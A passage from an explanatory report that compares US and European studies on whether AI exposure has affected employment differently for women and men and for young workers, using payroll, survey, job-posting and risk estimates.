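| Least exposed, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 points |
| Least exposed, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 points |

Since November 2022, the gap has been only 0.6 points a year wider in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. On the dashboard, the researchers call it "slightly higher" where exposure is higher. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, quotes them as saying the gaps are "not noticeably correlated with AI exposure". Over the past year, the gap was twice as wide in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed, the opposite of Pew's pattern. But the least exposed group has only about 22,000 young workers, if they are spread across the groups like everyone else, so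 a few large employers could move a one-year figure.

Lichtenberg also writes that most of the gap comes from women's concentration in exposed occupations, but this seems to be wrong for the gap in total growth. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, a difference of about 6 percentage points a year. The share of young women in the two most exposed groups is 14.5 points higher than the share of young men, which would lower women's total growth by about 0.9 points a year (0.145 × 6). Women's slower growth within the groups lowers it by another 1.4 to 2 points, if the three middle groups resemble the two in the table.

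The researchers attribute only the part of the gap related to AI exposure to differences in the jobs young women and men hold. Young women more often work in shrinking occupations, but they would have fallen behind young men even if both had held the same mix of jobs.

### Comparing the payroll figures with Pew's

Pew found that the gap widens steeply with exposure, while the payroll data show a gap of similar size at every level of exposure. When Pew's figures are converted to yearly rates, the two sources disagree more about the less exposed jobs than about the office jobs that have received most of the attention. At the software developers' exposure score, the reconstructed model has men's employment growing about 2.2 points a year faster than women's, close to the 2.0 points in the most exposed payroll group. At the construction laborers' score, men do slightly worse than women in the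 model, but young men in the least exposed payroll group were ahead by 1.4 points a year.

Age could explain some of the difference. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample, while Pew counted workers of all ages. If older men are leaving construction and factory work faster than young men are entering it, men's total employment there can fall while young men's grows. Retirements among women who have spent decades in office work would also affect Pew's estimates but not the payroll figures for young workers. The dashboard's charts of men's and women's employment in older age groups are a better match for Pew's analysis than the figures for ages 22 to 25.

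The two sources also cover different jobs. The CPS includes the self-employed and people who work for new firms. ADP's records cover employees, and the lab keeps only firms with five years of records, so its figures leave out jobs at firms that have opened or closed. This could matter in construction, where many people work for themselves or for small contractors. The lab warns that its sample doesn't represent the whole US labor market or all of ADP's clients. But payroll counts avoid the population error that inflated the CPS count of employed men. Correcting that error would put men further behind women in the least exposed jobs in Pew's analysis, so the two sources would differ even more.

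Pew compared men and women within the same occupation, while each payroll group contains about 146 occupations. Young women in the least exposed group may work in slower-growing occupations than the young men there. A breakdown by detailed occupation would show whether the 1.4-point gap remains within occupations.

The most important difference may be the baseline, which is 2017–19 for Pew and November 2022 for the lab. If men gained more jobs than women in exposed occupations during the recovery from the pandemic, only Pew's estimates would include that gain. The counts of full-time office workers fit this explanation, because men's lead there had appeared by 2023.

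The starting date could also explain why the two sources disagree about exposed occupations as a whole. In Pew's analysis, employment grew more where exposure was higher. In ADP's payroll data, employment across all ages has grown in every exposure group since November 2022, but most slowly in the two most exposed. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6%. Repeating Pew's analysis from late 2022 would show how much of each disagreement the starting date explains.

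### The study behind the dashboard

The dashboard grew out of the "Canaries in the Coal Mine" paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The paper's November 2025 version, which used ADP records through September 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had grown by 6% to 9%. Salary trends differed little by age or exposure.

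Firms that stop hiring because of problems unrelated to AI may happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs. To account for this, the researchers compared workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month, so a freeze that affected all of a firm's jobs equally would not change the result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations still fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. The result did not depend on technology firms or on jobs that people can do from home.

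The paper's six main findings include no estimates by sex, but one result can be compared with Pew's results by education. In occupations with few college graduates, employment trends differed by exposure for workers up to age 40, not just for the youngest. Experience may protect workers less in these occupations. This fits the falling employment that Pew found among women without a degree in more exposed jobs, but not the rising employment among men. The comparison is also loose, because the researchers grouped occupations by their share of graduates rather than grouping workers by their own education.

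If AI mainly hurt young workers, it would not obviously hurt women more than men. Men in sales and office jobs tend to be younger than women in those jobs. If employers stopped hiring young people for them, men's employment could fall by a larger percentage than women's, the opposite of Pew's gap. Employment grew more slowly for young women than for young men at every exposure level, which would offset some of this.

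In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall among young workers at 19%, up from 15% in data through July 2025. The 19% follows from the changes of −11% and +10% given above (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. According to Richardson, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs has declined year over year for 33 consecutive months. At ages 26 to 30, employment in these jobs fell 2.6% over the year to June 2026, and ADP Research puts the decline at 2.1% for the year to July.

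The revision also gives several reasons for caution. The shortfall shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the difference between more and less exposed young workers predates the widespread use of generative AI. That difference is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the strongest part of the 2025 version, still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers set up the model. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update had already found that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 and that earlier declines were probably not due to AI.

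Despite these weaknesses, the divergence among young workers is real, though its cause is uncertain. Remote work is one possible cause. Lichtenberg cites a New York Fed study by Emanuel and colleagues that attributes much of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work, but the Stanford researchers still find a slowdown after accounting for it.

### Before generative AI

Studies of the decade before ChatGPT suggest that women were gaining ground on men in AI-exposed occupations, so the gap Pew found may need a new explanation. *Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that employment between 2012 and 2022 grew faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. In highly exposed occupations, women's employment grew faster than men's. The underlying analysis controlled for other technologies,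 international trade and how easily firms could move the work abroad.

The OECD doubts that AI favored women and points instead to women entering well-paid professions that men had dominated. Across 22 countries, including the United States, women's share of chief executives rose from 25% to 32% over the decade, and their share of science and engineering professionals rose from 27% to 31%. These shifts imply that the number of women in these jobs grew much faster than the number of men. For example, if the number of male chief executives had stayed the same, the number of female chief executives would have had to rise by 41% for women's share to reach 32%.

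Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Women's Employment in Europe*, found that women's employment tended to grow more in jobs with greater AI exposure in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. They grouped each country's workers by occupation and economic sector, and measured the women in each group as a share of the country's total employment. Ten percentiles more AI exposure was associated with a 2.2% or 2.9% increase in that share, depending on the exposure measure. The estimates for men and women together were only about half as large, so women must have gained more than men.

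One of the two measures links advances in AI to the abilities an occupation requires, and the other compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. Women are common in occupations with medium to high exposure on the abilities measure, but on the patent measure they are common in occupations with low exposure. Greater exposure was associated with gains for women on both measures, so the result is less likely to be an accident of how exposure was scored. The association was stronger in countries where women's education had risen more relative to men's, and where more women were already in the labor force in 2011. Both patterns fit the explanation that educated women were moving into professional work.

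Neither study can provide the placebo comparison that Pew's analysis needs. Their exposure measures cover an earlier kind of AI, such as software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, and most of the countries are European. More importantly, women's gains seem to have come largely in graduate professions, while Pew found its gap among workers without degrees. The OECD notes that clerical jobs are highly exposed and employ many women without tertiary education, but it gives no separate growth figures for them.

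For those women, older research on automation may be a better guide. Albanesi and colleagues cite two American studies covering 1980 to 2017, which found that women's share of employment tended to fall in occupations more exposed to automation, as women left routine work for jobs that involve more abstract thinking. Because clerical jobs are largely routine, women's share may already have been falling in exposed clerical jobs long before ChatGPT, while rising in exposed professions.

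Generative AI could have changed the pattern, perhaps because men took it up sooner. The OECD cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks. Those figures are from the technology's early days, and women's use has risen since.

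### Young graduates and the timing of growth

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that studies pay and working conditions, used the CPS to examine whether AI was hurting recent graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* combines several measures of AI exposure into a score on which the average occupation is 0. Graduates aged 22 to 27 averaged 1.00, and workers of the same age without a four-year degree averaged −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. If AI were driving the weak job market, unemployment should have risen more among the graduates.

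This is reasonable evidence against AI as the main cause of young people's difficulties in general. It is weaker evidence about women without degrees, because an average of −0.61 combines exposed office jobs with construction and warehouse work. Office and administrative support employed 11.8% of young workers without a degree and 9.9% of young graduates. A problem confined to these jobs might not show up in an average for the whole group. Unemployment rates also omit people who have stopped looking for work.

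EPI's figures on employment by occupation are more useful for understanding Pew's results. Each year in the table covers the twelve months ending that March. The middle column is growth since 2019 divided by growth since 2023.

| Occupations | 2019–26 | 2019–23 | 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | +19.2% | +13.6% | +4.9% |
| Professional and related | +9.7% | +6.4% | +3.1% |
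| Office and administrative support | −7.2% | −9.8% | +2.9% |
| Sales and related | −10.2% | −9.8% | −0.4% |
| Services | +1.4% | −4.5% | +6.2% |
| Farming, construction, installation and production | −3.7% | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| Transportation and material moving | +19.1% | +18.4% | +0.6% |

Managerial and professional work, most of which is highly exposed to AI, grew strongly over the whole period, in line with Pew's finding for all workers. But most of that growth came before the spring of 2023. Since then, service jobs such as cooking, cleaning and home care have grown fastest. The apparent relationship between exposure and growth therefore depends on the starting date, so the slower growth in exposed occupations in the payroll data since late 2022 seems less inconsistent with Pew's finding.

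The decline in office employment also came before 2023, and employment has risen by 2.9% since then. Stock clerks were reclassified out of the office group in 2020, which exaggerates the decline and probably explains much of the jump in transportation and material moving. If generative AI has eliminated any office jobs, it has so far eliminated fewer than other factors have added.

### Job postings

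Employment changes slowly, so a fall in demand for workers may appear first in job advertisements. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for signs of this in postings that the data company Lightcast had collected from company websites and job boards. Smith's article links to their post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026).

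Their exposure measure, which the AI company Anthropic developed, differs from Pew's. A task scores highly if AI could do most of it, if it appears in records of AI use, and if people hand it over to AI rather than work on it with AI. Occupations score between 0 and 1, with 40% of workers in occupations that score 0 and fewer than 10% in occupations that score 0.4 or more. The economists counted occupations that score 0.2 or more as highly exposed, and got similar results with other cutoffs.

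They then tracked the quarterly difference in postings between more and less exposed occupations, setting it to zero in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. If AI had reduced demand, postings in the two groups should have moved together until then and diverged afterward. Postings in exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before the release, and its pace did not clearly change afterward. The difference stopped growing after 2023, even as more people used AI.

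Postings for junior jobs in exposed occupations also did not fall relative to those for senior jobs. This seems to conflict with the ADP payroll data, in which the youngest workers fare worst. Both could be true if employers advertise as many junior jobs as before but fill more of them with experienced people. The difference could also arise because Lightcast's postings cover the whole market, while ADP's sample leaves out new firms. The postings are stronger evidence than the payroll records about when demand weakened, but weaker evidence about who ended up with a job.

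Job postings can fall without employment falling, because employers advertise fewer vacancies when workers in an occupation quit less often. Postings also don't show whether a man or a woman gets the job, so the study can't be used to confirm or refute the gap Pew found. It does make AI a less likely explanation for the general slowdown in hiring. Lichtenberg cites a June 2026 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that likewise attributes most of young workers' difficulties since 2023 to a broad decline in job openings.

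More recent figures show some recovery in job openings. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led openings in October 2026. The openings rate across the economy reached 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025, but the hiring rate held steady.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 estimate seems harder to reconcile with Pew's finding that employment grew in exposed occupations. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000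 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

Employment can grow and still fall short of its earlier trend. Suppose a group of occupations had 100 jobs in 2018 and its earlier trend pointed to 112 by 2026, but it actually has 107. Burning Glass would report a shortfall of five jobs, while Pew would report growth of 7%.

The loss of 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, about 2% of the total, is real but largely obscured in Pew's comparison. White-collar employment was near its peak in the first months of Pew's later period, and Pew averaged those months with the weaker ones that followed. The decline is also small enough for earlier growth to outweigh it. An occupation that grew by 10% between 2018 and early 2023 and then lost 2% would still show growth of about 9% in Pew's comparison.

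The two counts may also define white-collar work differently. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) defines the core white-collar sectors as finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. If the November count uses the same definition, it covers industries, while Pew's analysis covers occupations. An accountant at a hospital works in a highly exposed occupation but not in a white-collar industry, and the reverse is true of a janitor at a bank. If hospitals and schools hired managers and accountants while banks and software firms cut staff, exposed occupations could grow as white-collar industries shrank.

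Pew also seems to have given every occupation equal weight, whereas Burning Glass counted jobs, so large occupations dominate its total.

The number of missing jobs depends on the trend used. A straight line through 2005–19 assumes that white-collar industries would have kept growing as they did then, even if the working-age population grew more slowly. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. They say it comes from workers who were never hired, not from layoffs, which matches the payroll finding on young workers. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but nearly unchanged in the economy as a whole. That difference is a more direct hint of an effect of AI than the 1.5 million missing jobs, but it is still only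 an association.

The published totals combine men and women, so they would be consistent with Pew's gap whether men or women held most of the missing jobs.

### Estimates of who is at risk

Some widely quoted figures about women and AI do not measure employment. Researchers at Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organization, estimated how many workers would struggle if AI took their jobs. ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women’s Employment Meets the AI Stress Test* puts the total at 6.1 million workers with high exposure and a low ability to adapt, about 86% of them women. Most are in clerical and administrative jobs.

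A worker's ability to adapt depends on savings, age, transferable skills and the number of other jobs nearby. A 60-year-old secretary in a small town with few savings would score poorly. A young financial analyst in New York might be just as exposed but have a much better chance of finding similar work. Mark Muro of Brookings told CBS News that the result is "more about what women do in the economy rather than what they are".

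The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, built on this work in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins, 2026). It found that women held 83% of jobs in the 15 occupations with the highest exposure and the lowest ability to adapt, compared with 47% of all jobs. Women were at least half the workers in each of these occupations except property appraisers and assessors.

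The two sources' figures of about 6 million cover different groups. The Brookings and GovAI estimate of 6.1 million includes both men and women, which implies about 5.2 million women. Goldman and colleagues count 6 million women, or roughly 7.2 million workers including men.

Neither estimate means that these workers have lost their jobs or will lose them. The estimates also describe a different inequality from Pew's gap. If employers cut the same percentage of men's and women's jobs in each of these occupations, far more women than men would lose their jobs, but there would be no gap within any occupation. Pew's gap could also appear in occupations where most people would easily find another job. The risk estimates are most useful for deciding whom to help if clerical employment falls. Studies of employment are needed to tell whether it has fallen.

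### The results side by side

| Source | Population | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | US workers of all ages | 2017–19 to January 2023–June 2026 | Growth per exposure point | Men +6.3%, women +0.2% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Employees aged 22–25 at long-standing ADP clients | November 2022 to mid-2026 | Yearly growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations | Women −4.5% and +1.3%; men −2.5% and +2.7% |
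| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees aged 22–25 on ADP payrolls | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones | 19% shortfall |
| OECD | Workers in OECD countries | 2012–22 | Growth in highly exposed occupations | Faster for women than for men |
| Albanesi and colleagues | Workers in 16 European countries | 2011–19 | Change in women's share of total employment per ten percentiles of exposure | +2.2% to +2.9% |
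| EPI | US workers aged 22–27 | Two to three years to early 2026 | Unemployment of graduates and nongraduates | Similar increases |
| Liberty Street Economics | US job postings | 2018–25 | Postings in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones | Decline that began before ChatGPT |
| Burning Glass and RAISE US, in Irwin and Brown | US white-collar jobs | 2026, against the 2005–19 trend | Difference from trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs |
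| Brookings and GovAI, in ZipRecruiter | US workers with high exposure and low ability to adapt | None (risk estimate) | Number of workers and women's share | 6.1 million, about 86% women |
| Goldman and colleagues | US workers in 15 vulnerable occupations | None (risk estimate) | Women's share | 83% |
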